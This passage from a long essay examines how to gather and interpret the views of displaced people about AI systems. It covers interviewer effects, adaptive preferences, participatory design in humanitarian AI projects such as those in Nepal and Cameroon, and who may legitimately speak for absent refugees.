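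Some refugees may have exaggerated their complaints to a fellow Rohingya, and the two teams of interviewers had different training. Still, 119 people told a Rohingya interviewer about threats, and it is hard to believe that all of them made this up. The comparison can't show how much of the gap came from the interviewers' ethnicity and how much from their apparent link to aid. To find out, researchers would have to vary whom the interviewers said they worked for.

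An experiment in Sierra Leone comes closer to isolating the effect of aid. In *The white-man effect*, Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi (2015) had people in 60 villages play a game in which one player receives money and decides how much to give away. When a white foreigner was present, players gave 19 percent more on average, and their gifts no longer matched how much they contributed to public projects. But with the foreigner there, people in villages that had seen more aid gave less, and more of them thought the game was a test of who should get aid. They may have given less because looking generous might make them seem too well off to need help.

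A woman who thinks an AI company will fund her camp's clinic may praise its chatbot, while one who thinks the company is choosing whom to help may stress how badly the chatbot has served her. Because dependence can push answers in either direction, researchers cannot correct them by subtracting a fixed amount for politeness.

The interviewer matters most for political questions. *Be Wary of Those Who Ask* (Di Maio and Fiala, 2020) reports an experiment in Uganda in which the interviewer made little difference to many answers but could account for over 30 percent of the variation in political preferences. People may answer a little more candidly if they have met the interviewer before. Baseler and colleagues surveyed 836 small-business owners in Kampala, some of them refugees, and randomly assigned some to an interviewer they had already met. On topics such as refugees and domestic violence,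 this group gave fewer socially approved answers, by 0.15 standard deviations, but the evidence is weaker after correcting for the number of comparisons.

### Wanting less

An adaptive preference is one shaped by deprivation or a lack of options. The philosopher Jon Elster explained the idea in *Sour Grapes* (1983) through the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. The fox believes what he says, so privacy and a friendly interviewer would not change his answer. Elster thought this adjustment happens without the person noticing, unlike a monk's deliberate choice to give up wealth. In his view, a preference is less suspect if the person was free to do otherwise and still held it.

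The economist Amartya Sen argued that satisfaction is a poor measure of how well people are doing, because people who have been poor for a long time often adjust their hopes to what seems possible. His best-known example is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Widows were generally worse off than widowers, but only 2.5 percent of them described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with nearly half of the widowers. An aid agency that handed out medicine according to those answers would have given most of it to the men.

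In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and didn't seem to resent this until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. She argued that governments should secure certain capabilities for everyone, such as being able to live in good health, whether or not people ask for them. Each person may then decide whether to use them, just as someone with enough food may still fast.

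The philosopher Serene Khader argued in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that deprivation can distort what people want, but that outsiders are too quick to conclude that it has. Many preferences that look distorted to outsiders are sensible compromises among bad options. In her view, an aid worker who suspects that deprivation has distorted a woman's preference has a reason to discuss it with her, but is not entitled to overrule her.

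In *Accountability as Resistance*, Dovi describes a refugee in West Africa who was having sex with an aid worker to get food. When investigators asked her to name him, she refused because he would be fired, "and then how will I feed my child and myself?" Her answer shows that she kept quiet because she expected a complaint to end her food supply, though an outsider might take her silence to mean that she had come to accept the abuse. Dovi concludes that institutions need incentives to give people like her better choices. The agency should make sure that she can get food without the man and then fire him, since only firing him would leave her hungry and keeping him on would let him exploit others.

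### A refugee who says she doesn't mind

Suppose a refugee had to give an aid agency her fingerprints and iris scan to get food, and she tells an interviewer that she doesn't mind the agency's algorithm keeping them. Sen and Nussbaum would ask whether she has stopped expecting privacy because officials have inspected her tent and papers for years. Khader would first ask what she gets in return.

| What lies behind "I don't mind" | What she would tell a friend | What she would do if food no longer depended on the data |
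|---|---|---|
| Fear or politeness | She minds | Ask the agency to delete the data |
| A bargain | She minds, but her children have to eat | Ask the agency to delete the data |
| An adaptive preference | She doesn't mind | Leave the data at first, then perhaps change her mind |
| A settled view | She doesn't mind | Leave the data |

If she has made a bargain, her answer is rational, but it applies only to that bargain. A developer might read it as evidence that refugees are relaxed about biometric data and design a border-control system accordingly. That system would then collect the data she had agreed to exchange for food, without giving her any food.

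She may also have good reasons not to mind the scan. If she lost her papers when she fled, it may be her only proof of identity, and an agency that deleted it to protect her privacy would harm her.

An adaptive preference and a settled view can look the same in a single interview. Her reasons may offer a clue, but people can give good reasons for wants they have adjusted to their circumstances. The agency would learn more by giving her a real choice and seeing what she does with it over the following months. If she still leaves the data in place after a year, the agency has little reason to think she would prefer something else.

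### Do answers outlast the crisis?

Researchers would ideally test whether displacement changes people's values by interviewing the same people before and after they flee. Few have managed this, because nobody knows in advance who will have to flee, and interviewers tend to lose touch with those who do. In one large survey, researchers interviewed the same Ukrainian refugees repeatedly from June 2022 to May 2025, but the survey began only after the refugees had left home.

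Better evidence exists for other disasters. In Japan, Chie Hanaoka and colleagues (2018) used a survey that had questioned the same people before and after the 2011 earthquake. Men who had felt stronger shaking became more willing to take risks, and the change was still there five years later. Most of these men had not lost their homes, so the finding may not apply to refugees. But it suggests that changes caused by a crisis can last, and that what people said beforehand is not necessarily their truer view. A refugee's views about borders, for example, may have changed because of what she learned by crossing one with her children.

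Answers given during a war can also be partly stable. In July 2022 and again in the winter of 2024–25, researchers asked Ukrainians in largely the same places which outcomes of the war they would accept. People categorically rejected Russian control both times, but by the second survey they were less opposed to neutrality and to giving up territory. The two surveys questioned different people, so they show how overall opinion moved but not who changed their mind. The rejection of Russian control looks like a value, while views on neutrality and territory look more like preferences that changed as the war went on. AI developers could expect a similar mix in answers about AI. A displaced woman may still believe after the war that a machine must not betray people in hiding, but change her mind about whether it should recommend official advice when the government changes.

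Some people will change their answers by mistake. If one yes-or-no answer in ten is a mistake, 18 percent of people whose views stay the same (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) will still give different answers in two interviews. Researchers therefore also need to re-interview people who were not displaced. If 18 percent of them changed their answers and 30 percent of displaced people did, displacement might explain only the 12-point difference.

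### Corrections that respect the speaker

One objection to doubting these answers is that it is paternalistic. Circumstances shape what everyone wants, but hardly anyone proposes discounting a California programmer's answers because he has never needed to hide. If developers may set aside whatever a refugee says as a product of her deprivation, they can ignore her while believing they are being considerate.

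The objection is a good reason not to replace her answer with a guess about what she would want in a better life. It is a weaker reason to treat "I don't mind" as permission. If the agency offers to delete her data, she can decline, so the offer doesn't overrule her. If she answered out of fear or because she had given up on privacy, it lets her change her answer. But if she says that the agency must not keep her data, it has no good reason to wonder whether deprivation made her say so. Developers should therefore generally trust objections more than acquiescence. The villages in Sierra Leone suggest an exception, since people may overstate their needs when they think that aid depends on it.

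Privacy helps people who are afraid or polite to answer truthfully. A respondent can listen to recorded questions through headphones and tap her answers on a screen, so that nobody nearby knows what she was asked. Baseler and colleagues cite an experiment in Malawi in which this method led to more reports of violence in schools than face-to-face interviews did. They also cite one in Bangladesh, where people reported more workplace harassment when the researchers changed a random subset of answers to "yes". If software does this to 20 percent of answers and 44 percent end up as "yes", the true figure is (44 − 20)/80, or 30 percent. Anyone recorded as saying yes can blame the software, which might satisfy an employer, but a militia that finds the records may punish everyone in them.

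Giving people a real alternative helps when their answers may reflect bargains or adaptive preferences. An agency that wants to know what refugees think of biometric registration could offer a ration card that works without a scan, with the same food and the same length of queue. If using the card meant waiting an extra hour in the sun, people might accept the scan just to avoid the wait. The offer also has to be permanent, because refugees might sensibly refuse a card that could stop working when the trial ends, even if they disliked being scanned.

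Asking again later gives people a chance to change their minds, and it works best if the developer has promised to act on the new answer. Sending the same interviewer back may make people a little franker. But to find someone again, researchers must keep a record of where she is, which may be what she fears most. They could instead give people a phone number to call, but they would then hear mainly from those who have a phone and feel strongly.

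Researchers can also take their results back to the people they interviewed and ask what needs correcting. Vinck and Pham (2026), in *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*, argue that people in crises have a right to refuse certain ways of being represented and to challenge how others use their data. Albrecht (2025), in *Does the United Nations need agents?*, recommends that communities be able to approve or change what AI systems say in their name. After a survey about chatbots, an interviewer could read out the draft conclusion, "refugees accept that agencies keep their biometric data", and a woman who took part could add "because we have to eat".

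She should be able to do that in private, since a public meeting would put her in front of onlookers again. Researchers also need to be careful about which results they bring back. A list experiment hides each person's answer, but a report that 30 percent of a particular village want the militia's crimes exposed could put the whole village in danger. Results on a subject like that are safer if they cover a whole province.

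## What happened when affected communities helped to build AI systems?

Participatory design involves the people a system will affect in deciding what is built and how. It is meant to give them more influence than correcting a survey's draft conclusions, which can change what a report says about people like them. A few projects have tried participatory design with AI in poor, disaster-prone or war-torn countries, but they differed greatly in how much they let people decide.

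### From being asked to being in charge

In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein compared citizen participation to a ladder, with manipulation on the bottom rung and citizen control at the top. *Participatory AI for humanitarian innovation*, a 2021 briefing paper from the British innovation foundation Nesta, sorts AI projects into four similar levels of participation. The table adds control as a fifth level and applies each level to a chatbot about food aid in a refugee camp.

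| Level | What people do | In the camp |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Give views that developers may ignore | Residents answer a survey about chatbots |
| Contribution | Carry out one task in the development | Residents record sample questions in their own language |
| Collaboration | Work with the technical team at several stages | Residents help to choose the topics and test the answers |
| Co-creation | Also help to start and oversee the project | A residents' committee and the agency decide together whether to build it |
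| Control | Can overrule everyone else | The committee can switch it off |

A project's place on this scale is weak evidence of its results, since people can attend ten workshops without changing anything. A simple test is to ask which decision the community changed. Residents might get the agency to shorten the chatbot's answers, which changes its style, or to stop storing their questions, which could affect their safety.

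Nesta reviewed existing projects and found almost none in which people directly affected by an AI system had helped to create it at any stage. Co-creation usually involved the system's frontline users, such as hospital staff. Nesta also cites a study by Elrha, a British humanitarian organisation, which found that only 33 percent of humanitarian innovation projects had consulted affected communities while developing their product.

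### Predicting what people need after a flood

Nesta then tried to do better by working with the Red Cross societies of Nepal and Cameroon on two prototypes between April 2021 and May 2022. Nesta's *Localising AI for crisis response* (2022) describes the prototypes.

After a disaster, the Nepal Red Cross hands out standard packages of goods such as blankets, clothes, buckets and soap. Recipients had complained for years that the packages did not meet their needs. The new tool, NFRI-Predict (for "non-food relief items"), was meant to predict which items a household would consider essential after a flood. Red Cross volunteers asked more than 3,000 households in two districts about a list of 22 items. The team then trained a logistic regression, which it chose because people can see how the model reaches a prediction. This simple model gives a weight to each fact about a household, such as its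 size or the material of its house, and converts the total into a probability.

| Stage | Nepal | Cameroon |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Red Cross staff, who knew of recipients' complaints | Red Cross staff and volunteers |
| Supplying data | More than 3,000 households | The Red Cross, from existing records of community feedback |
| Shaping the model | Staff, local officials and residents | Staff |
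| Judging the prototype | Staff, local officials and residents | Volunteers |
| Running and overseeing the tool | Outside the project | Outside the project |

Nesta classes both projects as collaboration. The clearest change in Nepal was that the team removed ethnicity from the model because of local preferences, after staff, officials and residents discussed which facts the model should use. The model was about as accurate without it. This change passes the test, because without the workshops the data scientists would probably have kept a fact that people did not want an aid tool to use.

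But removing ethnicity may have made the model less accurate for some people. When the team checked it for bias, it was worse at predicting the clothing preferences of two ethnic groups. A model that ignores ethnicity may be less able to learn that one group wears saris and another does not. Nesta does not say whether the change caused the problem. If it did, members of those two groups would be the best people to judge whether the change was still worthwhile.

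The accuracy scores also look better than they are. Nesta reports an F1 score of 0.91 for health and hygiene items and 0.86 for shelter and clothing. The F1 score combines precision (P), the share of items predicted to be essential that really were, with recall (R), the share of essential items that the model found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Most respondents had called most items essential, and NFRI-Predict often failed to recognise the ones they did not need. A model can have this fault and still score well. If households call 90 out of 100 items essential, a useless model that always predicts "essential" has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is about 0.95. NFRI-Predict's fault was milder, and Nesta considers it fairly harmless because the Red Cross already treats every item as essential. But recipients had complained about that practice. Making each household choose between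 items, such as a blanket and a bucket, might have produced more useful data, because few people will tell an aid agency that they don't need something free.

In the evaluation, 22 staff at the Kathmandu headquarters worked in eight small groups and imagined using the tool. Six groups rated it better than the current process at matching people's needs and at serving the most vulnerable, and five thought it would be faster. These ratings reflect what staff hoped for, since none of them had used the tool after a real flood. In Mustang, a mountain district that had supplied no training data, Red Cross staff also liked the tool but would use it only if the team retrained it on local data. This condition could have become a real local veto, but the project ended before anyone had to comply with it.

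It is also unclear how many people took part. IFRC Solferino Academy's *Collective Crisis Intelligence* (2022), which the two Red Cross societies helped to write, reports attendance of over 1,000 at the Nepalese workshops, but Nesta's figures add up to fewer than 200.

### Answering rumours in Cameroon

The Cameroonian tool, Report and Respond, dealt with rumours about COVID-19. A Red Cross volunteer who heard one would text it in French. A model would assign it to one of eight categories and send back a response that staff had prepared. Another algorithm grouped unfamiliar rumours so that staff could notice new ones.

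Five Red Cross staff members improved the data by checking 530 comments from earlier community feedback, and the team dropped 130 comments whose labels at least two people thought were wrong. Five staff members also wrote new rumours to test the model, and its F1 score fell from 0.86 to 0.75. Their rumours were more like real speech and often belonged to several categories. For example, someone might believe both that masks spread the virus and that a minister profits from selling them. The model could not handle rumours that belonged to more than one category, and the team recommended fixing this in a later version.

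Volunteers got less out of helping with the labelling. Eleven of them labelled comments on their phones after a short briefing. When the team checked 50 of the results, 40 were wrong, and it used none of the results. Nesta blames the dull task, technical trouble and its own thin guidance. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), the sociologist Mona Sloane and colleagues warned that projects can present unpaid or unrecognised work as inclusion, which they called "participation-washing". Nesta knew of such concerns, since Sloane was one of its advisers and had reviewed its briefing paper. That paper distinguishes participation from the routine labour of crowdworkers, and the labelling task looks more like crowdwork. Paying the volunteers would have been fairer, but it would not have given them any decisions to make.

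In the evaluation, 17 volunteers in six groups compared the idea of the tool with their paper forms. All six groups expected the tool to speed up responses, and five thought it would help them meet people's needs. In a questionnaire, all 24 volunteers who attended agreed that "we should trust computers to help us understand community feedback", including some who did not fully understand the tool. Nesta treats this trust as a good sign, but the model was right about 92 percent of the time for one category of rumour and only 58 percent for another, so a volunteer who trusted it equally on both would often pass on the wrong response.

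The workshops did not include the residents whose remarks volunteers would text. Those residents might have objected to one of the categories, the belief that some people or institutions were making money from the disease. A woman whose clinic charged her for a test that should have been free would have good reason to believe this. The tool would send her a reply meant for a rumour, but she would need someone to investigate the clinic.

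Nesta said in 2022 that both tools needed more work before use. The Cameroon Red Cross had no permanent staff who could build AI models and no digital system for maintaining the data. According to the IFRC Solferino Academy, the Nepal Red Cross planned to put the project's recommendations into a new manual on relief items, and the Cameroon Red Cross wanted to use the same approach in other projects. Elrha's *Collective Crisis Intelligence for Frontline Responders* now lists the project as closed and its outputs as two reports, an online course and an explainer on a proposed AI safety label. There is no public sign that either tool went into regular use, so the model that people in Nepal changed probably never affected what anyone received after a flood.

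In *Harnessing AI for Humanitarian Impact*, Mandefro (2026) reviewed 11 AI projects for NetHope, a group that helps charities with technology. One of them, a platform called DEEP for analysing crisis reports, closed in 2024 because its funding ran out, although its users valued it. Mandefro blames donors who pay to build tools but not to maintain them. This lack of funding also limits participation, because a community cannot oversee a tool that has shut down.

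### Signpost and its chatbots

Since 2015, displaced people have sent questions online to Signpost, the International Rescue Committee's information service, and human moderators have answered them. An early Signpost FAQ told staff that chatbots could not meet the complex needs of the people it served, and that nobody could be sure chatbots would do no harm.

*AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (Beaty, 2024), an Associated Press story that the Taipei Times reprinted, described a pilot of humanitarian chatbots in El Salvador, Kenya, Greece and Italy. The chatbots worked in 11 languages and used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For example, a Salvadoran woman travelling through Mexico with her son could ask for shelter and get a list of places nearby. Local organisations checked the information, and staff took over complex or sensitive cases.

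Staff also decided what counted as a good answer. Under Signpost's quality framework, an answer should be sensitive to trauma, fit the person's question, do no harm and avoid promising too much. The last criterion came from protection officers, who had noticed the chatbots telling people what to do. The team considered measuring accuracy, speed and users' satisfaction separately, but decided that the four criteria already covered some of this. A mother looking for a bed at dusk might have chosen differently, because she would probably care more about whether the shelter is open than about being assured that her wellbeing matters.

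The International Rescue Committee reports that the early systems met its standards about 75 percent of the time and raised staff productivity by nearly 70 percent. About a quarter of the answers fell short, so staff had to review answers before sending them. According to Mandefro, Signpost's chatbots had trouble answering well in Farsi and Somali. *AI that Works for All*, a report on the grant programme that helped fund the work, puts the number of people served at 9,202. These figures don't show whether people found shelter or were safer than those who had dealt only with a human.

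Some critics in the Associated Press story thought such projects needed more input from the people they serve. Helen McElhinney, head of CDAC Network, an alliance that works on communication with people in crises, said that consulting displaced people takes time, but leaving them out creates safety and ethical problems. Degan Ali, who runs the aid group Adeso in Somalia and Kenya, pointed out that few local organisations have the staff to attend conferences on AI ethics.

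Using the service can be risky because a hostile government could exploit a record of where displaced people are and what they fear. The International Rescue Committee said it removed personal details and locations, and that the technology companies had agreed not to train their models on the data. These measures protect the woman in Mexico, but they also mean that what she writes cannot improve the underlying model for others in her position.

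In early 2025, the United States cut foreign aid. By 28 February, the International Rescue Committee had lost dozens of American grants. Health Policy Watch reported that 83 percent of the members of NEAR, a network of civil society groups in the Global South, had to pause programmes. Signpost relies on local groups like these to check its information.

The effect of the cuts on Signpost's own AI work is unclear. Signpost planned to bring AI pilots to ten more settings and five under-served languages by the end of May 2025, but its roadmap shows the work as only 17 percent complete and gives no reason. The International Rescue Committee later reported pilots in eight countries, up from four in 2024. So the expansion seems to have been slower than planned, though the cuts may not be the only cause.

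The organisation has kept building AI tools and now runs nearly a dozen projects. ALMA, still at an early stage, helps refugees and other newcomers to the United States with paperwork, services and job applications. aprendIA coaches teachers in crisis areas through messaging apps they already have. In north-eastern Nigeria it grew from about 400 teachers to 4,700, and the organisation expected more than 22,000 by the end of 2026. The organisation credits this growth to close work with teachers and a design that suits slow connections and local languages. The growth suggests that the tool is practical, but it isn't evidence that pupils learn more or that teachers' advice caused the growth.

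### Mediators in Yemen and speakers of small languages

*Supporting peace negotiations in the Yemen war through machine learning* (2022), by Miguel Arana-Catania, Felix-Anselm van Lier and Rob Procter, describes another project, in which the participants were peace mediators. The researchers used transcripts of Yemeni peace talks to develop tools that sort what the parties said by subject and help mediators follow each party's position. The researchers call their method participatory because the mediation team helped decide what the tools should do.

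The mediators clearly influenced the design, but ordinary Yemenis did not. It made sense to keep the group small, because negotiators might stop speaking frankly if outsiders could read the transcripts. But the tool only gives mediators a better picture of the people already at the talks. If nobody there mentions unpaid teachers, software that analyses the talks will not find them. Mediators could learn about them from consultations such as CMI's WhatsApp interviews, although those also reached mainly people with links to the parties.

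People have had more control in some language projects. According to a summary on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, 90 percent of the training data for language AI comes from just 17 languages. Masakhane, a network of African researchers and volunteers, set out to build translation systems for some of the others. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020), by Wilhelmina Nekoto and dozens of colleagues, reports results for more than 30 African languages and includes human checks of the translations for about a third of them. Contributors did not need formal training, and many became co-authors. Speakers could therefore help start work on their own languages instead of waiting for a company to decide it was worth the expense.

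Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, comes closest to the top of the scale. In 2018 it asked the public to read Māori phrases aloud and collected more than 300 hours of recordings in about ten days, which it used to build speech recognition. It kept control of the data, under a licence meant to ensure that any use benefits Māori. The broadcaster can refuse a company's request to use the data, which no participant in Nepal or Cameroon could do.

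Refusing may leave people who use a large company's products with worse speech recognition in Māori. Te Hiku Media had a trusted name and its own engineers, and it worked in a country at peace. A community scattered by war may have none of these advantages, and a voice recording might identify someone in hiding. People from the same community who live safely abroad could record the language instead.

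### Who chooses where a refugee lives?

Refugees have little or no say in some algorithms that affect them far more than a chatbot does. Officials usually decide which town each resettled family goes to. *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (2018), by Kirk Bansak and colleagues, proposed using software to help them choose. A model uses the records of earlier refugees to predict each new arrival's chance of finding work in each town. The software then finds the assignment with the highest total of these chances, given the number of places in each town. In tests on past data from the United States and Switzerland, refugees' employment was roughly 40 to 70 percent higher than under existing practice.

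These refugees supplied data but made no decisions. At the other extreme, families could rank the towns and take turns choosing. Avidit Acharya, Bansak and Jens Hainmueller proposed a compromise in *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching* (2022), in which officials set a minimum for average predicted employment. Each family in turn then gets its favourite town among those that still allow the whole group to reach the minimum.

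Suppose three families arrive and three towns have one place each.

| Family | Chance of work in the mill town | In the port | In the city | The family's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 20% | City, port, mill town |
| B | 30% | 50% | 40% | Mill town, city, port |
| C | 20% | 30% | 40% | Port, city, mill town |

Family A asks for the city but cannot have it, because the best possible average for the three families would then be 30 percent, below the minimum of 40 percent. It then asks for the port and gets it, because an average of 40 percent is still possible. Family B gets the mill town, its first choice, and family C gets the city.

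| Rule | Family A | Family B | Family C | Average chance of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest employment | Mill town (3rd choice) | Port (3rd choice) | City (2nd choice) | 50% |
| Families' rankings | City (1st choice) | Mill town (1st choice) | Port (1st choice) | 27% |
| Rankings, with a 40% minimum | Port (2nd choice) | Mill town (1st choice) | City (2nd choice) | 40% |

Under the combined rule, no family can gain by lying about its ranking, because the ranking only selects among the towns still open to it. But the minimum determines how much the rankings matter. At 50 percent, only the assignment with the highest employment is allowed, so the rankings change nothing. At 25 percent, everyone gets their first choice. An agency could truthfully say that it had asked refugees where they wanted to live, while setting a minimum that made their answers irrelevant. To give refugees real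 influence, it would have to let them help set the minimum, or at least publish how often people got their first choice.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a good outcome. The American data recorded whether a refugee had a job 90 days after arriving. By that measure, a nurse who starts working at a meatpacking plant in her second week counts as a success, while one who spends six months requalifying counts as a failure. Refugees might prefer to be judged on their work after five years, or on whether they live near family.

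Re:Match, a pilot by the Berlin Governance Platform and the Canadian organisation Pairity, asked displaced Ukrainians in Poland what they needed and wanted in a new home, and asked German municipalities what they could offer. An algorithm then matched people with municipalities. This approach suits people who don't know the country well. A mother in Warsaw may have no opinion on Kiel or Düsseldorf but know that her son needs a school for deaf children. The answers could change where a family went, a much larger decision than any that residents influenced in Nepal. The pilot was too small to show whether people matched this way fared better.

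### Two ways of involving people in Kakuma

*EMPATHIA* (2025) presents a system that also considers more than employment, but its developers did not ask refugees what they wanted. Three AI agents assess the emotional, cultural and ethical aspects of a refugee's placement, and the system recommends one of five host countries. The developers tested it on survey profiles of 6,359 working-age people from Kakuma, a large refugee camp in Kenya, and judged the results against what practitioners would expect. They report 87.4 percent "validation convergence", a measure of how often the system's own checks settled on a recommendation.

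That percentage does not show that the recommendations were good for anyone. No refugee moved because of them, and nobody asked the 6,359 people whether the suggested country suited them. If practitioners wrongly expect Somali women to prefer countries with large Somali communities, a system that meets their expectations will repeat the mistake, even for a woman hiding from her relatives. A project that considers culture on refugees' behalf can look participatory even when they took no part in it.

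The developers could reply that this was an early test, and that asking thousands of people about imaginary placements might have raised false hopes. That concern is serious, because people in Kakuma may wait many years for resettlement. But even a few dozen conversations about what makes a country suitable could have shown which considerations the three agents had missed, and interviewers could have explained clearly that no places were on offer.

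In December 2024, CDAC Network and the media organisation FilmAid Kenya ran a pilot in which refugees in the Kakuma camp and the neighbouring Kalobeyei settlement discussed how AI should be designed and governed. CDAC Network's *Addressing power dynamics in participatory AI for crisis-affected communities* calls it the first documented effort of its kind with refugees. The pilot revealed large gaps between the theory of participatory AI and humanitarian practice. CDAC Network warns that without meaningful participation, humanitarian AI may become an extractive experiment on the people it is supposed to help.

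### Can local advice change a general-purpose model?

When residents of Nepal objected to the use of ethnicity, the team could remove that input from its small model. A large language model has no list of inputs to edit, and it serves millions of people who want different things. In *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024), Harini Suresh and colleagues argue that affected communities cannot meaningfully shape a model meant for every purpose. They suggest that people take part closer to where the model is used. A sector, such as journalism or medicine, could develop shared data, rules and tests, and each community could then decide how to use the model for a particular task.

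For Signpost, this would mean that aid groups and displaced people agree on common tests for any chatbot that answers questions about shelter or asylum. People in a given town could then choose which topics the chatbot may handle and when it must pass a question to a human. This seems more realistic than expecting a displaced woman to influence the training of a model in California, but it would not change the answers her landlord gets from the chatbot he uses.

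Aid groups could still give developers a reason to improve the model itself if they tested several models on questions that displaced people had written, published the results and bought only from companies that passed. Mandefro wants communities to help decide how developers design, test and govern the tools, and also asks if communities should have a say in whether to use predictive models at all. Agencies should raise that question at the start of a project, because once they have a grant to build a chatbot, residents can hardly choose another social worker instead.

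There is some evidence that participation improves results, the best of it from WeBuildAI, a project with a food charity in Pittsburgh that Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described in 2019. The charity's staff, food donors, volunteer drivers and recipient organisations each compared pairs of possible deliveries, and the researchers used the answers to model each person's priorities. For every new donation, each model ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings into a recommendation. When tested on records of past donations, these recommendations shared out food more fairly than the charity's staff had, without making deliveries less efficient.

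None of the humanitarian projects made a comparison like this. In Nepal, the Red Cross could have given some villages the standard package and others the items that the tool recommended, then asked people a month later what they had used, sold or gone without. A third group of villages, where the tool used only inputs chosen by data scientists, would have shown how much the residents' advice contributed. Even the Pittsburgh project has a gap that such a trial could avoid, because the recipients who helped to design it were organisations that hand out food and spoke for the people who ate it.

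## Who may speak for people who are absent?

The Pittsburgh food charities served as proxies. A proxy is a person, organisation or model whose answers stand in for those of absent people. A developer who cannot reach the people in a besieged town has to use some kind of proxy, even if it is only a colleague guessing what they would say.

### Five kinds of human proxy

| Proxy | Who chooses it | What it tends to know | What it may gain | Who can dismiss it |
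|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home government | Voters, a party or an army | Laws, languages, national statistics | Aid, recognition, information about opponents | Voters, if elections are free |
| Aid agency | Member states or a board | Needs and complaints across many camps | Funding and a larger role | Donors and governments |
| Refugee-led organisation | Its founders or members | Daily life in one community | Grants, contacts, standing | Members, if they have a vote |
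| Emigrants | Themselves, or whoever invites them | The language, and how things were when they left | Influence at home, status abroad | Whoever invited them |
| Online workers of the same nationality | A panel company | The life of a connected person | Pay | The company |

Many refugees fled the government that would speak for them. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee is someone outside their country who has a well-founded fear of persecution and therefore cannot or will not rely on that country's protection. An AI company that asked Sudan's army-led government how chatbots should discuss the war would be consulting one side of it. Displaced Ukrainians mostly fled a foreign army, so their government is a more plausible proxy. Sometimes it is unclear who the government is. For years after the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, the UN left Afghanistan's seat with diplomats of the government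 the Taliban had overthrown, and Afghans could not dismiss either the Taliban or those diplomats.

Aid agencies usually have the broadest knowledge of what displaced people need, but they answer mainly to the states that fund them. The UN General Assembly elects the High Commissioner for Refugees. The present one, Barham Salih, was once a refugee, but refugees had no vote on his appointment. Agencies also have interests of their own. UNHCR keeps refugees' iris scans, for example, so it has a stake in the answer if a developer asks it whether aid agencies should keep them.

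The head of a refugee-led organisation may live near the people she speaks for, who can tell her directly when she gets something wrong. But some of these organisations have a single founder, one foreign funder and no members' vote. In *International Non-Governmental Organizations, the All-Affected Principle, and Social Justice Organizations*, Rubenstein points out that local groups have a reason to adapt to what their funders expect, and that outsiders who "amplify" other people's voices choose which ones to amplify. Invitations to speak will probably go more often to a young man with good English and a laptop than to a widow who organises the water queue.

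Emigrants can often speak more freely than people at home, although their relatives may be punished for it. But emigrants' knowledge goes out of date, and they may call for changes that only people at home will have to live with. Ahmad Chalabi left Iraq as a boy and later led an exile group that pressed the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein. When Iraqis voted in December 2005, his party won no seats.

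Online workers are the cheapest proxies for people who are absent. A woman in Lagos who rates chatbot replies knows a lot about Nigeria, but she may never have seen a displacement camp in Borno, in the north-east. The people in Borno didn't choose her to speak for them, and she never offered to. A company that reports her ratings as "Nigerian preferences" makes her their spokesperson without telling her.

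### How someone becomes a spokesperson, and what they owe

In *Speaking for Others* (2024), the philosopher Wendy Salkin defines an informal political representative as someone whom an audience treats as speaking for a group, although nobody elected or formally selected them. If a man complains to the council about his street, and the councillors take him to be speaking for the neighbourhood, he becomes its informal representative, perhaps without knowing or wanting it.

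People who speak for an absent group can do it a lot of good, since they may be the only ones who mention its interests in public. They can also make concessions they have no right to make. In 1895 the Black educator Booker T. Washington told an audience in Atlanta that agitating for social equality was folly, and pledged Black Americans' patience to white southerners. W. E. B. Du Bois, his best-known critic, attacked him for these concessions.

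Salkin argues that informal representatives must take care not to cause losses to the people they speak for. Those who speak for oppressed groups should also consult them, be open about what they are doing, tolerate dissent, welcome criticism, and work to get others to treat the group more fairly. If they can't consult people beforehand, they may do so afterwards. If an audience has pushed someone into the role, that person may reasonably refuse some of these burdens. The audience has duties too, because it created the role.

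The duties of audiences may matter most for AI companies. Suppose a company invites a Syrian engineer to a workshop and writes in its notes that "refugees want franker answers about smugglers". She has now influenced the rules for millions of people she has never met. A company that took Salkin's argument seriously would first ask whether she was willing to speak for anyone but herself. It would also look for refugees who disagree with her.

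Consulting people is still different from letting them choose who speaks for them. In *Who Elected Oxfam?*, Montanaro takes up a question that *The Economist* asked in 2000 about the aid group Oxfam and similar organisations. She argues that self-appointed representatives can be democratic without an election if the group they claim to speak for can authorise them and hold them to account. A refugee association might meet this test if its members could vote, leave or publicly disown its leaders. In *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives*, she argues that the democratic promise of such representatives lies in their ability to identify and mobilise the people a decision affects, including people who live in different electoral districts. But she warns that they may come to serve their donors instead.

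Hardly any proxy for people without internet access could pass this test, because those people may never learn that the proxy exists. In *Accountability in an unequal world* (2007), Rubenstein proposed surrogate accountability for cases where people cannot punish the powerful. A third party sets the standards, gathers the information or imposes the penalty on their behalf. For example, a European regulator could fine an AI company whose model helped people hunt down refugees.

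The refugees would be safer, but they would have no control over the regulator, which might drop the case without telling them. Rubenstein accepts this and thinks surrogate accountability is usually worse than the ordinary kind. She also thinks it should be judged by different criteria. One could ask whether the fine made the company treat the refugees better, but it would make little sense to ask whether they had elected the regulator.

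In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Alcoff argued that a speaker's social position affects what their words mean and whether people believe them, and that privileged people who speak for the less privileged have often made matters worse for them. One of her examples is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote in the first person about the lives of Indigenous women. Indigenous writers asked her to "move over", because listeners were paying attention to her instead of them, and she agreed.

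Alcoff thought people could sometimes speak for others, since silence also has effects and can be a comfortable excuse. She wanted anyone considering it to examine why they want to speak, how their position influences what they say, whom they answer to and what effects their words have.

### A law for Congolese miners

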